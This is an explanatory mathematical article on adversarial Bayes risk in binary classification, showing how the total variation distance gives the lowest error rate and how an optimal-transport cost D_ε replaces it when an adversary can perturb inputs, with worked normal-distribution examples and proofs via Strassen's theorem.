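# Adversarial Bayes Risk in Binary Classification and the Total Variation Distance

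## What is the Bayes risk, and why does it depend on the total variation distance?

A binary classifier assigns each input one of two labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Adversarial classification is the study of such classifiers when an adversary may alter each input slightly before it is labelled. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, recount how researchers spent years proposing defences for image classifiers, most of which were then defeated by stronger attacks. The failure of one defence does not show whether a better one exists. A lower limit on the error rate of every possible classifier answers part of that question, because no defence can get below it, and further work can reduce a defence's error rate by at most the gap between that rate and the limit.

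The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given problem with unaltered inputs. The limit for altered inputs builds on this older one. Even the best classifier usually makes some errors, because the two classes overlap. If a height of 172 cm is common among both men and women, no rule that uses only height can classify everyone of that height correctly. When the two classes are equally likely, the Bayes risk depends on their overlap only through the total variation distance between the class distributions.

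### The error of a decision region

Let p0 be the distribution of the input when the true label is 0, and p1 its distribution when the true label is 1. The two labels are equally likely. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, call such a pair of distributions a "binary experiment". A classifier is defined by its decision region A, the set of inputs it labels 1. It gives the label 0 to every input in the complement Aᶜ. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so a classifier's average loss is its error rate.

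An error can happen in two ways. An input with true label 0 may fall inside A, which has probability p0(A), or an input with true label 1 may fall outside A, which has probability p1(Aᶜ). Each label comes up half the time, so the error rate is

R(A) = ½ [ p0(A) + p1(Aᶜ) ].

Since p1(Aᶜ) = 1 − p1(A), this is the same as

R(A) = ½ [ 1 − ( p1(A) − p0(A) ) ].

Only the difference p1(A) − p0(A) depends on the classifier, and the error is lowest when that difference is largest. The total variation distance, TV for short, is by definition the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. Textbooks often put absolute value bars around the difference, but this changes nothing, because exchanging A for its complement only flips the sign. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

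R*(0) = ½ [ 1 − TV(p0, p1) ],

where the zero stands for an adversary with no power to move the inputs. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, recover this formula as the zero-budget case of their theorem on adversarial risk. It is much older than that theorem. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, treats it as well known and credits Reid and Williamson, who themselves point to papers from 1967 and 1977 on the relation between classification risk and measures of this kind.

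If p0 and p1 are identical, TV is 0 and the risk is ½, the same as random guessing. If they do not overlap, TV is 1 and some classifier makes no errors. Between these extremes, the risk falls linearly, by five percentage points for each 0.1 increase in TV.

### The best region, and an example with numbers

To find the region that attains the minimum, write p0(x) and p1(x) for the densities of the two distributions at a point x (for discrete inputs, read probabilities for densities and sums for integrals). The difference to maximise is then

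p1(A) − p0(A) = ∫ over A of [ p1(x) − p0(x) ] dx.

Adding a point x to A helps if p1(x) is above p0(x) and hurts if it is below. The best region therefore consists of the points where p1 is higher than p0. The classifier with this region is the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more likely label at each input. Points where the densities are equal can go on either side. Frank (2024) notes in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that the Bayes classifier is unique, apart from differences of probability zero, exactly when these ties have probability zero. If the densities are continuous, they are equal on the boundary of the region.

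The same argument gives the risk as an area. At a point x, the label 1 contributes ½ p0(x) to the error and the label 0 contributes ½ p1(x). The Bayes classifier pays the smaller of the two everywhere, so

R*(0) = ½ ∫ min{ p0(x), p1(x) } dx,

which is half the area under the lower of the two density curves. A classifier that tosses a coin at some inputs cannot improve on this, because at each such input it pays a weighted average of the two amounts.

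For example, the normal distributions N(0,1) and N(2,1) have means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1. Their density curves cross at 1, halfway between the means, and the second curve is higher to the right of 1. The best region is therefore everything above 1. An input from N(2,1) falls there with probability 0.841, and an input from N(0,1) with probability 0.159. The total variation distance is the difference, about 0.683. The Bayes risk is ½(1 − 0.683), or about 0.159, so no rule can classify more than about 84% of these inputs correctly.

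For two normal distributions with equal spread, Bhagoji and colleagues' formulas reduce in one dimension to TV = 1 − 2Q(α) and a Bayes risk of Q(α). Here α is half the distance between the means, in standard deviations, and Q(α) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds α. In the example, α is 1. The risk would be 0.309 if the means were one standard deviation apart and 0.023 if they were four standard deviations apart.

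These figures assume full knowledge of p0 and p1. A learner with a finite set of examples has to estimate the boundary and will usually do somewhat worse. If the learner can only choose from a limited family of classifiers, such as neural networks of one fixed design, the formula still gives a lower bound on the error, but there may be no classifier in the family that attains it. In the example above, the best rule is a single cut-off, so even the simplest family contains it.

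### Unequal priors

Often one label is more common than the other. Let π0 and π1 be the probabilities of the two labels before anyone looks at the input (their priors), with π0 + π1 = 1. The point-by-point argument goes through with weighted densities. The best classifier predicts 1 where π1 p1(x) is larger than π0 p0(x), and the Bayes risk is

∫ min{ π0 p0(x), π1 p1(x) } dx.

*Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* also gives this integral and covers the case where the input carries no information about the label. The Bayes risk is then the smaller of the two priors, because always predicting the more common label is optimal.

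Suppose that in the normal example 90% of inputs have label 0. The weighted curves now cross at about 2.10, and the Bayes risk falls to about 0.070. Leaving the cut-off at 1 would still give a risk of 0.159, which is worse than the 0.10 from ignoring the input and always answering 0.

When the two classes have different priors, the total variation distance alone does not determine the Bayes risk. For example, a medical test might be positive for 20% of healthy people and 70% of ill people. The total variation distance between the two distributions of results is then 0.5, and with equal priors the Bayes risk is 0.25. If only 10% of the people tested are ill, the Bayes risk is 0.10, achieved by calling everyone healthy, because even among those who test positive, the healthy outnumber the ill by 18 to 7. A second test might be positive for no healthy people and half of ill people. It has the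 same total variation distance and the same risk with equal priors, but its risk is 0.05 when 10% of the people tested are ill. The short formula with TV therefore applies only to equally likely classes, and the priors are equal from here on unless stated otherwise.

### Three forms of the total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set, and in classification these sets are the possible decision regions. This form also shows that processing the input beforehand cannot lower the Bayes risk. Roch (2023), in *Coupling*, proves that applying the same function to draws from two distributions never increases the total variation distance between them. Any decision region for the processed inputs corresponds to the set of original inputs that the function maps into it, so processing creates no new classifiers.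 Compressing an image or extracting features from it may make a good rule easier to find, but the best achievable error rate stays the same or rises.

A second form measures the distance between the density curves:

TV(p0, p1) = ½ ∫ | p1(x) − p0(x) | dx.

The integral is the L1 distance between the densities. The factor ½ appears because both curves enclose an area of 1, so the area between them where p1 is higher equals the area between them where p0 is higher. The L1 distance counts both areas, while the total variation distance, the largest gap in probability over sets, is just one of them. For the first medical test, the differences are 0.5 on negative results and 0.5 on positive results, so the L1 distance is 1 and the total variation distance is 0.5. The area under each curve consists of the overlap, which is the area under the lower curve, and one of these two equal areas, so the overlap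 equals 1 − TV.

The third form uses couplings. A coupling of p0 and p1 is a joint distribution for a pair of random points (X0, X1) in which X0 on its own has distribution p0 and X1 on its own has distribution p1. The definition leaves open how the two points depend on each other, so a given pair of distributions usually has many couplings. The total variation distance is the smallest probability, over all of them, that the two points differ:

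TV(p0, p1) = min over couplings of P(X0 ≠ X1).

The medical test shows how much the choice of coupling matters. We can draw the healthy person's result and the ill person's result independently. We can also draw one random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and use it to determine both results, as *Coupling* (Levin, 2010) does for biased coins. The healthy person's result is then positive if U is at most 0.2, and the ill person's if U is at most 0.7. Under both couplings, the healthy person tests positive with probability 0.2 and the ill person with probability 0.7.

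| Healthy person's result (X0) | Ill person's result (X1) | Independent draws | Shared random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.06 | 0 |
| Positive | Positive | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Probability that they differ | | 0.62 | 0.50 |

With the shared number U, the results differ only when U is between 0.2 and 0.7. This happens with probability 0.5, which is the total variation distance, so no coupling can make them differ less often.

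The reason lies in an observation about classifiers which Bhagoji and colleagues use in a more general form. If X0 and X1 are the same point, a classifier has to give them the same label, and the label is wrong for one of them. The two error probabilities p0(A) and p1(Aᶜ) must therefore add up to at least P(X0 = X1), whatever the region A, and

R(A) ≥ ½ P(X0 = X1) for every classifier and every coupling.

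Any coupling therefore gives a lower bound on the error rate of every classifier. The independent draws in the table coincide with probability 0.38, so every rule for reading the test has an error rate of at least 0.19. The shared random number gives a stronger bound of 0.25. The obvious rule, which calls a person ill when the test is positive, has an error rate of ½(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25. This equals the bound, so both the rule and the coupling are optimal.

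Roch gives a construction that always closes the gap, the maximal coupling. It puts as much probability as possible on coincidence:

1. With probability 1 − TV, draw one point from the overlap of the two distributions (the lower curve, rescaled so that its area is 1) and use it for both X0 and X1.
2. Otherwise, draw X0 from the part of p0 that lies above p1, and independently draw X1 from the part of p1 that lies above p0, each again rescaled.

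In the second case the points always differ, because the two excess parts sit on separate regions. Adding the overlap and the excess gives X0 the distribution p0 and X1 the distribution p1. For the medical test, the overlap is 0.3 on negative results and 0.2 on positive ones. With probability 0.5 both people get the same result, which is negative three times out of five. Otherwise the healthy person tests negative and the ill person tests positive. This reproduces the last column of the table. Roch's proof covers finite sets of outcomes, and the result extends to the continuous spaces that matter for images. In the example with N(0,1) and N(2,1), the two points coincide under the maximal coupling with probability 0.317, which is twice the Bayes risk.

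All three forms give the same number, but only the coupling form has an obvious way to account for the distance between points. Total variation ignores how near two different points are. For example, the sum of n fair coin tosses, counted as +1 for heads and −1 for tails and divided by √n, has a distribution close to N(0,1) when n is large, by the central limit theorem. Yet its total variation distance from N(0,1) is 1 for every n, because the scaled sum takes only n + 1 values and a normal distribution gives any finite set of values probability zero. A classifier that checks whether an input is one of those values has zero error, but arbitrarily small changes to the inputs can make it fail. The coupling form can be relaxed to require only that X0 and X1 lie close together, rather than coincide. The transport cost D_ε uses this relaxation to extend total variation to inputs that an adversary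 can move.

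## How does a perturbation budget change the error of a given classifier?

A fixed classifier usually makes more errors when an adversary can move the inputs, and the increase depends on how much probability lies close to the decision boundary. In the standard model, the adversary sees the input x and its true label, knows the decision region A, and may replace x with any point x′ satisfying ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. The norm ‖·‖ defines distance. In the plane, the allowed points form a disc around x under the Euclidean norm and a square under the maximum norm, where each coordinate may change by up to ε.

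The model places no limit on the adversary's computing power. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) points out that definitions of this kind only require that a point causing an error exists within the budget, even if finding it is computationally infeasible. The resulting error rate is therefore an upper bound on the error that any real attack with the same budget could cause.

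### From moved points to expanded sets

Take an input x with label 0. The classifier gets it wrong after the move if x′ lies in A. The adversary can therefore force an error exactly when some point of A lies within ε of x. The set of all such x is the ε-expansion of A:

A⊕ε = { x : ‖x − a‖ ≤ ε for some a in A }.

*On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) derives this form from the symmetry of the ball. If a step h leads from x to a, then the step −h leads from a back to x. So the set of points that the adversary can push into A is the union of the balls of radius ε around each point of A. This expansion contains A because the adversary may leave an input unchanged.

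For an input with label 1, the error occurs if x′ lies outside A. The adversary can force it exactly when x lies within ε of the complement, that is, in (Aᶜ)⊕ε. With equally likely labels, the adversarial risk of the classifier is

R_ε(A) = ½ [ p0(A⊕ε) + p1((Aᶜ)⊕ε) ].

When ε = 0, this is the ordinary error rate R(A). Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, writes the same quantity as the average over inputs of the supremum of the 0-1 loss in the ε-ball around each input. The two forms agree because the supremum is 1 exactly when some point in the ball is misclassified.

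The sets A and Aᶜ have no points in common, but their expansions overlap in a band around the boundary. The adversary can force an error at any point of this band, whichever label the point has. Subtracting the ordinary error rate leaves the price of the perturbations:

R_ε(A) − R(A) = ½ [ p0(points outside A within ε of A) + p1(points of A within ε of Aᶜ) ].

A perturbation budget ε adds errors on inputs that the classifier labels correctly when they are unperturbed but that lie within ε of the region where it gives the other label. This band of inputs widens as ε grows, so the risk of a fixed classifier never falls. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, so its risk is ½ at every budget. Awasthi and colleagues note that the best classifier is also harder to find, because its labels cannot be chosen one point at a time. The label at one point affects the loss at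 every point within ε of it.

### Erosion, and why it does not reverse an expansion

The ε-erosion of A is the set of points whose whole ε-ball lies inside A:

A⊖ε = ( (Aᶜ)⊕ε )ᶜ.

These are the points that the adversary cannot push out of A. A label-1 input stays correctly classified exactly when it lies in the erosion, so p1((Aᶜ)⊕ε) = 1 − p1(A⊖ε), and

R_ε(A) = ½ [ 1 − ( p1(A⊖ε) − p0(A⊕ε) ) ].

This has the same form as the formula for the ordinary error rate, except that the label-1 probability is taken over a smaller set than A and the label-0 probability over a larger one.

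Expansion and erosion undo each other for some sets but not for others. With ε = 1, eroding the interval [0, 10] gives [1, 9], and expanding that gives [0, 10] again. But eroding [0, 1.5] gives the empty set, because none of its points is at least 1 away from the outside, and expanding the empty set leaves it empty. Expanding first and then eroding can fill gaps. Expanding the pair of intervals [0, 2] and [3, 5] by 1 gives the single interval [−1, 6], and eroding that gives [0, 5], which includes the gap between the original intervals.

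In the plane, a set's shape matters as well as its size. For example, with the Euclidean norm and ε = 1 again, eroding a square with sides of length 10 leaves a square with sides of length 8. Expanding the smaller square restores the straight sides but rounds the corners, because each original corner is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the smaller square, which is more than ε. The lost area is 4 − π, about 0.86 out of 100. With the maximum norm, the balls are squares, so expansion restores the original square exactly.

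Eroding and then expanding can only remove points from A, while expanding and then eroding can only add them. Awasthi and colleagues prove that neither operation raises the classifier's adversarial risk. When erosion comes first, the new region has the same erosion as A, so the label-1 inputs that were safe remain safe. The new region is also contained in A, so it exposes no further label-0 inputs. For example, suppose a classifier labels [0, 1.5] as 1 and everything else as 0, and the adversary has a budget of 1. The adversary can push every label-1 input out of the interval and can push label-0 inputs between −1 and 2.5 into it. Removing the interval from the region labeled 1 protects those label-0 inputs without adding any errors.

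### The cut-off at 1 under attack

For N(0,1) and N(2,1), the Bayes classifier assigns label 1 to every point above 1. This region expands to everything above 1 − ε, and its complement expands to everything up to 1 + ε. A draw from N(0,1) exceeds 1 − ε with the normal tail probability Q(1 − ε). By symmetry, a draw from N(2,1) falls at or below 1 + ε with the same probability. The adversarial risk is therefore Q(1 − ε).

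| Budget ε | Label-0 inputs open to attack | Label-1 inputs open to attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 1 | up to 1 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | above 0.5 | up to 1.5 | 0.309 |
| 1 | above 0 | up to 2 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | above −0.5 | up to 2.5 | 0.691 |
| 2 | above −1 | up to 3 | 0.841 |

A budget of half a standard deviation nearly doubles the error rate. Once ε exceeds 1, the risk exceeds ½, and a classifier that ignores the input does better. The adversarial Bayes risk never exceeds ½, so it is not always equal to the adversarial risk of the ordinary Bayes classifier.

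A cut-off at t, with label 1 still above it, has risk ½ [ Q(t − ε) + Q(2 − t − ε) ]. For ε below 1, this is smallest at t = 1, and the exact calculation for normal distributions confirms that no other kind of classifier does better. At ε = 1, every cut-off has risk ½. Above that budget, t = 1 becomes the worst cut-off. With ε = 1.5, a cut-off at 4 has a risk of about 0.503, against 0.691 for the cut-off at 1.

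### Moving points and moving distributions

So far the adversary has moved one input at a time. We can also picture it as replacing the whole distribution p0 by another distribution p0′, and p1 by p1′. To give this adversary a comparable budget, we need a distance between distributions that limits how far any of the probability mass travels. The W∞ distance (the ∞-Wasserstein distance) does this. It is the smallest r such that one distribution can turn into the other with no mass moving farther than r. In terms of couplings,

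W∞(p, p′) = min over couplings of the largest distance between X and X′,

where "largest" disregards events of probability zero. Frank cites a 2014 proof by Jylhä that some coupling always attains this minimum.

The W∞ distance between N(0,1) and N(2,1) is 2. Shifting every point by 2 turns the first into the second, and no coupling can keep all pairs closer than 2 because the average of X′ − X is 2 under every coupling. W∞ and total variation can differ sharply. If one distribution puts all its mass at 0 and another puts it all at 0.01, their total variation distance is 1 but their W∞ distance is 0.01. If the second distribution instead has 99% of its mass at 0 and 1% at 50, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the W∞ distance is 50.

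Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, connect W∞ to expansions. Among all distributions p′ within W∞ distance ε of p, the largest probability that any of them gives to A is the probability that p gives to the expansion of A:

max { p′(A) : W∞(p, p′) ≤ ε } = p(A⊕ε).

The proof has two halves.

1. No p′ can do better. Take a coupling of p and p′ in which X and X′ are never more than ε apart. Whenever X′ lies in A, the point X is within ε of a point of A and so lies in A⊕ε. Hence p′(A) ≤ p(A⊕ε).
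2. Some p′ does this well. Move each point of A⊕ε to a point of A within distance ε, and leave all other points where they are. The new distribution is within W∞ distance ε of p, and it gives A exactly the probability p(A⊕ε).

The second half needs a technical theorem, which Pydi and Jog provide, to ensure that one can choose the destinations so that they yield a proper probability distribution.

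The adversary can choose p0′ and p1′ separately, so it maximises p0′(A) and p1′(Aᶜ) independently. The formula above applies to each, and the sum is the adversarial risk R_ε(A). Moving points and moving distributions therefore give the same risk. In the normal example with ε = 0.5, the adversary can shift the two distributions towards each other, to N(0.5,1) and N(1.5,1). The ordinary error rate of the cut-off at 1 on this pair is Q(0.5), or 0.309, which matches the table.

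Randomness does not help the adversary either. In their 2019 paper, Pydi and Jog let it choose x′ at random, with a strategy that depends on the input and the label, and prove that the adversary's best result equals that of one with a W∞ budget. Under a budget on the average distance moved, the adversary could instead leave most inputs unchanged and move a few farther than ε. Pydi and Jog show that the risk under such averaged budgets (the p-Wasserstein distances with finite p) is never lower than under W∞, so only the W∞ budget matches a limit that applies to every input.

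### When the expansion has a probability at all

The formula for R_ε(A) requires the expanded sets to have probabilities. Probability distributions on ordinary space assign probabilities to Borel sets, which are the sets built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. An expansion is a union of balls, one for each point of A. Since A usually has uncountably many points, the expansion of a Borel set need not be a Borel set.

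The expansion of a Borel set need not be Borel, as Pydi and Jog show with a counterexample in three dimensions. They start with a Borel set in the plane whose projection onto one axis is not Borel, and bend the piece of plane containing it into half a cylinder of radius ε around that axis. Each point of the bent set is at distance exactly ε from its projection on the axis and farther from every other point of the axis. The expansion of the bent set therefore meets the axis exactly in the projection of the set. The expansion is not Borel, because otherwise this projection would be too.

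They repair this by extending the distributions rather than restricting the classifiers. The expansion of a Borel set is an analytic set, and every probability distribution on the Borel sets extends uniquely to the somewhat larger family of analytic sets. With p0 and p1 extended in this way, R_ε(A) is well defined for every Borel region A. In ordinary d-dimensional space with a norm, they also cover every region that has a well-defined volume. The key step is that the points at distance exactly ε from A form a set of volume zero. If p0 and p1 have densities, the risk is therefore the same whether the adversary may move an input by at most ε or only by less than ε.

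Other papers change the definition instead. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allow only moves shorter than ε, so the expansion is a union of open balls and therefore open. Another option is to include every point whose distance to A, taken as an infimum, is at most ε. That set is closed and causes no difficulty, but it can include some points from which the adversary cannot reach A with a move of length at most ε. If A is the open interval (0, 1), the point −ε is at distance ε from A, but a move of length ε takes it only to 0, which is not in A.

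These measurability issues don't arise for an open or closed region in ordinary space, and a classifier that compares a continuous score with a threshold has such a region. They matter in proofs about all possible classifiers. Pydi and Jog observe that neglecting measurability has led to incorrect proofs in the theoretical literature. The conference version of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues contained a false measurability claim for general metric spaces, which the extended version corrects.

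### What should count as an error after the move?

A more basic objection is that the formula for R_ε(A) compares the classifier's output at the moved point x′ with the true label of the original point x. If the move changes the correct label, the formula counts a correct output at x′ as an error.

Suppose an input is uniform between 0 and 10, and its true label is 1 exactly when it exceeds 5. A classifier with a cut-off at 5 makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. With a budget of 1, the adversary can move any input between 4 and 6 across the cut-off, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 0.2. An input of 4.8 moved to 5.3 counts as an error because it keeps its original label of 0, even though an unperturbed input of 5.3 has label 1.

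Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions in the literature by what each compares with the output at x′. R_ε(A) uses the definition they call "corrupted-instance" risk. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call this definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region definition "exact in the ball". The table applies all three definitions to the example with a budget of 1.

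| Definition | The move from x to x′ succeeds if the output at x′ differs from | Cut-off at 5 | Cut-off at 5.5 | Always answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance | the true label of x | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Prediction change | the output at x | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Error region | the true label of x′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Corrupted-instance risk measures how reliably a classifier recovers the original input's label from an altered copy. By this measure, the perfect rule is no better in this example than a cut-off at 5.5. Prediction-change risk measures only stability, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has zero risk even though it is wrong half the time. Error-region risk measures agreement with the true rule throughout the neighbourhood of each input. It is the only one of the three definitions under which the perfect rule always has zero risk.

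Under the corrupted-instance definition, the perfect rule can do much worse than in this example. Gourdeau and colleagues consider strings of bits whose label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping a bit in any of those positions changes the label, so an adversary with a budget of one bit gives the perfect rule a risk of 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that for another simple family of rules, a constant answer has a lower risk than the perfect rule. If the label is 1 exactly when three particular bits are all 1, and all strings are equally likely, the perfect rule has a risk of 0.5 at a budget of one bit, while always answering 0 has a risk of 0.125.

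*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that a perturbation that changes the true label should not count as adversarial, and that counting it creates the illusion of a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Under its modified definition, the classifiers that minimise the adversarial training objective are Bayes classifiers. The objection applies when small perturbations change the true label. When they don't, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide, as Diochnos and colleagues note. Whether they do depends on the data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* contrasts photographs of boats and dogs, which are far apart, with handwritten digits, where a few strokes can turn another digit into an eight.

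The error-region definition also has drawbacks. Measuring it requires the true label at every point the adversary might choose. Such labels are usually unavailable, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition. Error-region risk can also depend on inputs that never occur naturally. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every natural input agree and the label copies one of them, but no amount of data reveals which. Both possible rules are perfect on natural inputs, but flipping one bit makes them disagree, so every classifier has an error-region risk of at least ½ when measured against one of the two rules. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) still prefers this definition, because its learning problems put considerable probability near the decision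 boundary.

The error-region definition also requires a true label for each input, but when classes overlap, some inputs don't have one. In the normal example, an input of 1.2 may come from either distribution. Taking the Bayes classifier's labels as the truth would give it zero error-region risk by construction, even though it mislabels 16% of unaltered inputs. The corrupted-instance definition requires only the label that came with the original input, so it applies to any pair p0 and p1. The transport cost D_ε comes from this definition, and from here on "adversarial risk" means corrupted-instance risk.

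## What replaces the total variation distance when inputs can be perturbed?

The transport cost D_ε takes the place of the total variation distance. It is the smallest probability, over all couplings of p0 and p1, that the two points lie more than 2ε apart:

D_ε(p0, p1) = min over couplings of P(‖X0 − X1‖ > 2ε).

With equally likely labels, the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach is

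R*(ε) = ½ [ 1 − D_ε(p0, p1) ].

Bhagoji and colleagues proved a general form of this theorem in 2019. In December of that year, Pydi and Jog posted a shorter proof for attacks that can move each input only a limited distance. They presented it at a conference in July 2020.

The word "transport" comes from the theory of optimal transport, which assigns a cost to moving a unit of probability from x to x′ and finds the coupling of two distributions with the lowest total cost. In D_ε the cost is 0 for any distance up to 2ε and 1 for any greater distance. This cost is slightly older than the theorem. Dohmatob points out that Harel and Mannor studied it in 2015 under the name "perturbed variation", as a more robust substitute for total variation in statistical testing.

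### Why the threshold is twice the budget

If an input x0 with label 0 and an input x1 with label 1 are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both, so the adversary can move either input there. The classifier gives the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for one of the two. If the inputs are more than 2ε apart, the triangle inequality rules out any point within ε of both, so a classifier can label the two ε-balls differently.

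The factor is 2 because the adversary can move inputs of both classes. If it could move inputs of only one class, the same reasoning would give a threshold of ε. In spam filtering, for example, perhaps only the spammers disguise their messages.

This argument already proves half of the theorem. Take any region A and any coupling. Whenever X0 and X1 are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies either in A or in Aᶜ. In the first case X0 lies in A⊕ε, and in the second X1 lies in (Aᶜ)⊕ε. Therefore

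p0(A⊕ε) + p1((Aᶜ)⊕ε) ≥ P(‖X0 − X1‖ ≤ 2ε).

The left side is twice the adversarial risk, so R_ε(A) ≥ ½ P(‖X0 − X1‖ ≤ 2ε) for every classifier and every coupling. When ε = 0, this is the earlier bound based on P(X0 = X1).

The coupling determines how tight the lower bound is. For N(0,1) and N(2,1) with ε = 0.5, independent draws are at most 1 apart with probability 0.223, which gives a lower bound of 0.111. The coupling that shifts every point by 2 is optimal for the W∞ distance, but every pair is then 2 apart, so the bound is 0. The best coupling gives ½(1 − D_ε), which is 0.309 for this pair of distributions. It remains to show that classifiers can always achieve an adversarial risk arbitrarily close to this best bound.

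### Strassen's theorem

D_ε is a minimum over couplings, whereas R*(ε) is a lower limit over decision regions. Strassen's theorem of 1965 turns the first kind of problem into the second:

D_ε(p0, p1) = sup over closed sets A of [ p1(A) − p0(A⊕2ε) ],

where sup (supremum) means the least upper bound. At ε = 0 the right side is the definition of the total variation distance.

The easier direction follows from the fact that if X1 lies in A, then X0 either lies in A⊕2ε or is more than 2ε from X1. Hence p1(A) ≤ p0(A⊕2ε) + P(‖X0 − X1‖ > 2ε) for every coupling, so p1(A) − p0(A⊕2ε) never exceeds D_ε. In other words, if A holds more label-1 probability than there is label-0 probability within 2ε of it, every coupling must pair at least the excess with points more than 2ε away. The harder direction is to show that some coupling makes P(‖X0 − X1‖ > 2ε) equal to the supremum of this excess over all sets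 A.

For example, suppose that label-1 inputs sit at 0, 1 and 2 with probability ⅓ each, label-0 inputs sit at 3, 8 and 9 with probability ⅓ each, and ε = 1. The points 1 and 2 are both within 2ε = 2 of the label-0 point 3, but no other pairs with different labels are that close. Since 3 has probability ⅓, a coupling can put at most ⅓ on close pairs, so D_ε = ⅔. The set A = {0, 1, 2} gives the same value, because A holds all of p1 and its expansion by 2, which reaches from −2 to 4, holds ⅓ of p0.

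The harder direction is a case of Kantorovich duality, which links an optimal transport plan to an optimal pair of functions. When the distributions sit on finitely many points, finding the coupling is a linear program whose unknowns are the amounts of probability on each pair of points. Its dual program assigns weights between 0 and 1 to the points. Some optimal solution uses only the weights 0 and 1, so it defines a set, which is the A of the theorem. In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog prove a more general version by approximating arbitrary distributions with distributions on finite sets, solving each finite problem, and showing that a subsequence of the resulting couplings converges to an optimal one.

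### The proof

The adversarial risk of a region A is ½ [ 1 − ( p1(A⊖ε) − p0(A⊕ε) ) ]. If we consider only closed regions for the moment, the lowest risk is ½(1 − S), where

S = sup over closed sets A of [ p1(A⊖ε) − p0(A⊕ε) ].

By Strassen's theorem, the central theorem now comes down to the equality of two suprema:

sup [ p1(A⊖ε) − p0(A⊕ε) ] = sup [ p1(A) − p0(A⊕2ε) ].

On the left, the set shrinks by ε for one class and grows by ε for the other, while on the right the full change of 2ε applies to one class. The two sides are equal by three facts about closed sets in ordinary d-dimensional space.

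- The expansion and the erosion of a closed set are closed.
- Two expansions by ε amount to one expansion by 2ε, so (A⊕ε)⊕ε = A⊕2ε.
- As already noted, (A⊖ε)⊕ε ⊆ A ⊆ (A⊕ε)⊖ε.

**S is at most D_ε.** Take any closed A and put its erosion B = A⊖ε into Strassen's formula. Expanding B once gives a set inside A, and expanding again gives a set inside A⊕ε. So B⊕2ε ⊆ A⊕ε, and

p1(A⊖ε) − p0(A⊕ε) ≤ p1(B) − p0(B⊕2ε) ≤ D_ε.

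**S is at least D_ε.** Take any closed A and use its expansion C = A⊕ε as the decision region. The erosion of C contains A, and the expansion of C is A⊕2ε. Hence

p1(C⊖ε) − p0(C⊕ε) ≥ p1(A) − p0(A⊕2ε).

We can choose A to make the right side as close to D_ε as we like, so S ≥ D_ε. The two suprema are therefore equal, and the lowest risk among closed regions is ½(1 − D_ε). No other region has a lower risk, because the midpoint argument applies to every region whose risk is defined.

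The second inequality also shows how to build a good classifier. The classifier gives the label 1 to every point within ε of a set A with the largest shortfall. In the example with three points per class, this region is the interval from −1 to 3. It contains the ε-balls around the label-1 inputs 0, 1 and 2, so no allowed perturbation can cause those inputs to be misclassified. Of the label-0 inputs, only the one at 3 can be misclassified. The risk is ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, which equals ½(1 − ⅔).

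The 2019 text of Pydi and Jog's paper has a misprint in one displayed step of the first inequality, where p0(A⊖ε) should be p0(A⊕ε). The explanation that follows has the correct inclusion. As printed, the step is false. For example, if p0 puts all its mass at 0, p1 puts all its mass at ε, and A is the interval [0, 2ε], then D_ε is 0, but the erosion of A is the single point ε, so the misprinted difference is 1.

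### The proof by duality and chains

Bhagoji and colleagues consider a more general adversary, which can replace each input x with any point in a neighbourhood N(x). The transport cost between two inputs is 0 if their neighbourhoods share a point and 1 otherwise. The theorem requires the neighbourhoods to be closed, non-empty and suitably continuous in x, but they need not be balls. Dohmatob gives pixel erasure as an example of an attack that a general model of this kind can cover but a distance cannot.

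Their proof uses Kantorovich duality directly. The lowest transport cost equals the highest value of E[g(X1)] − E[f(X0)] over pairs of functions f and g that satisfy g(x1) − f(x0) ≤ c(x0, x1) for all x0 and x1, where c is the transport cost. Every classifier gives such a pair. If the classifier predicts class 1 on the set A, let g be 1 at the points that the adversary cannot push out of A, let f be 1 at the points that it can push into A, and let both be 0 elsewhere. If the adversary cannot push x1 out of A but can move x0 and x1 to the same point, that point lies in A, so the adversary can push x0 into A. The constraint therefore holds, and the value of the pair is one minus twice the classifier's adversarial risk.

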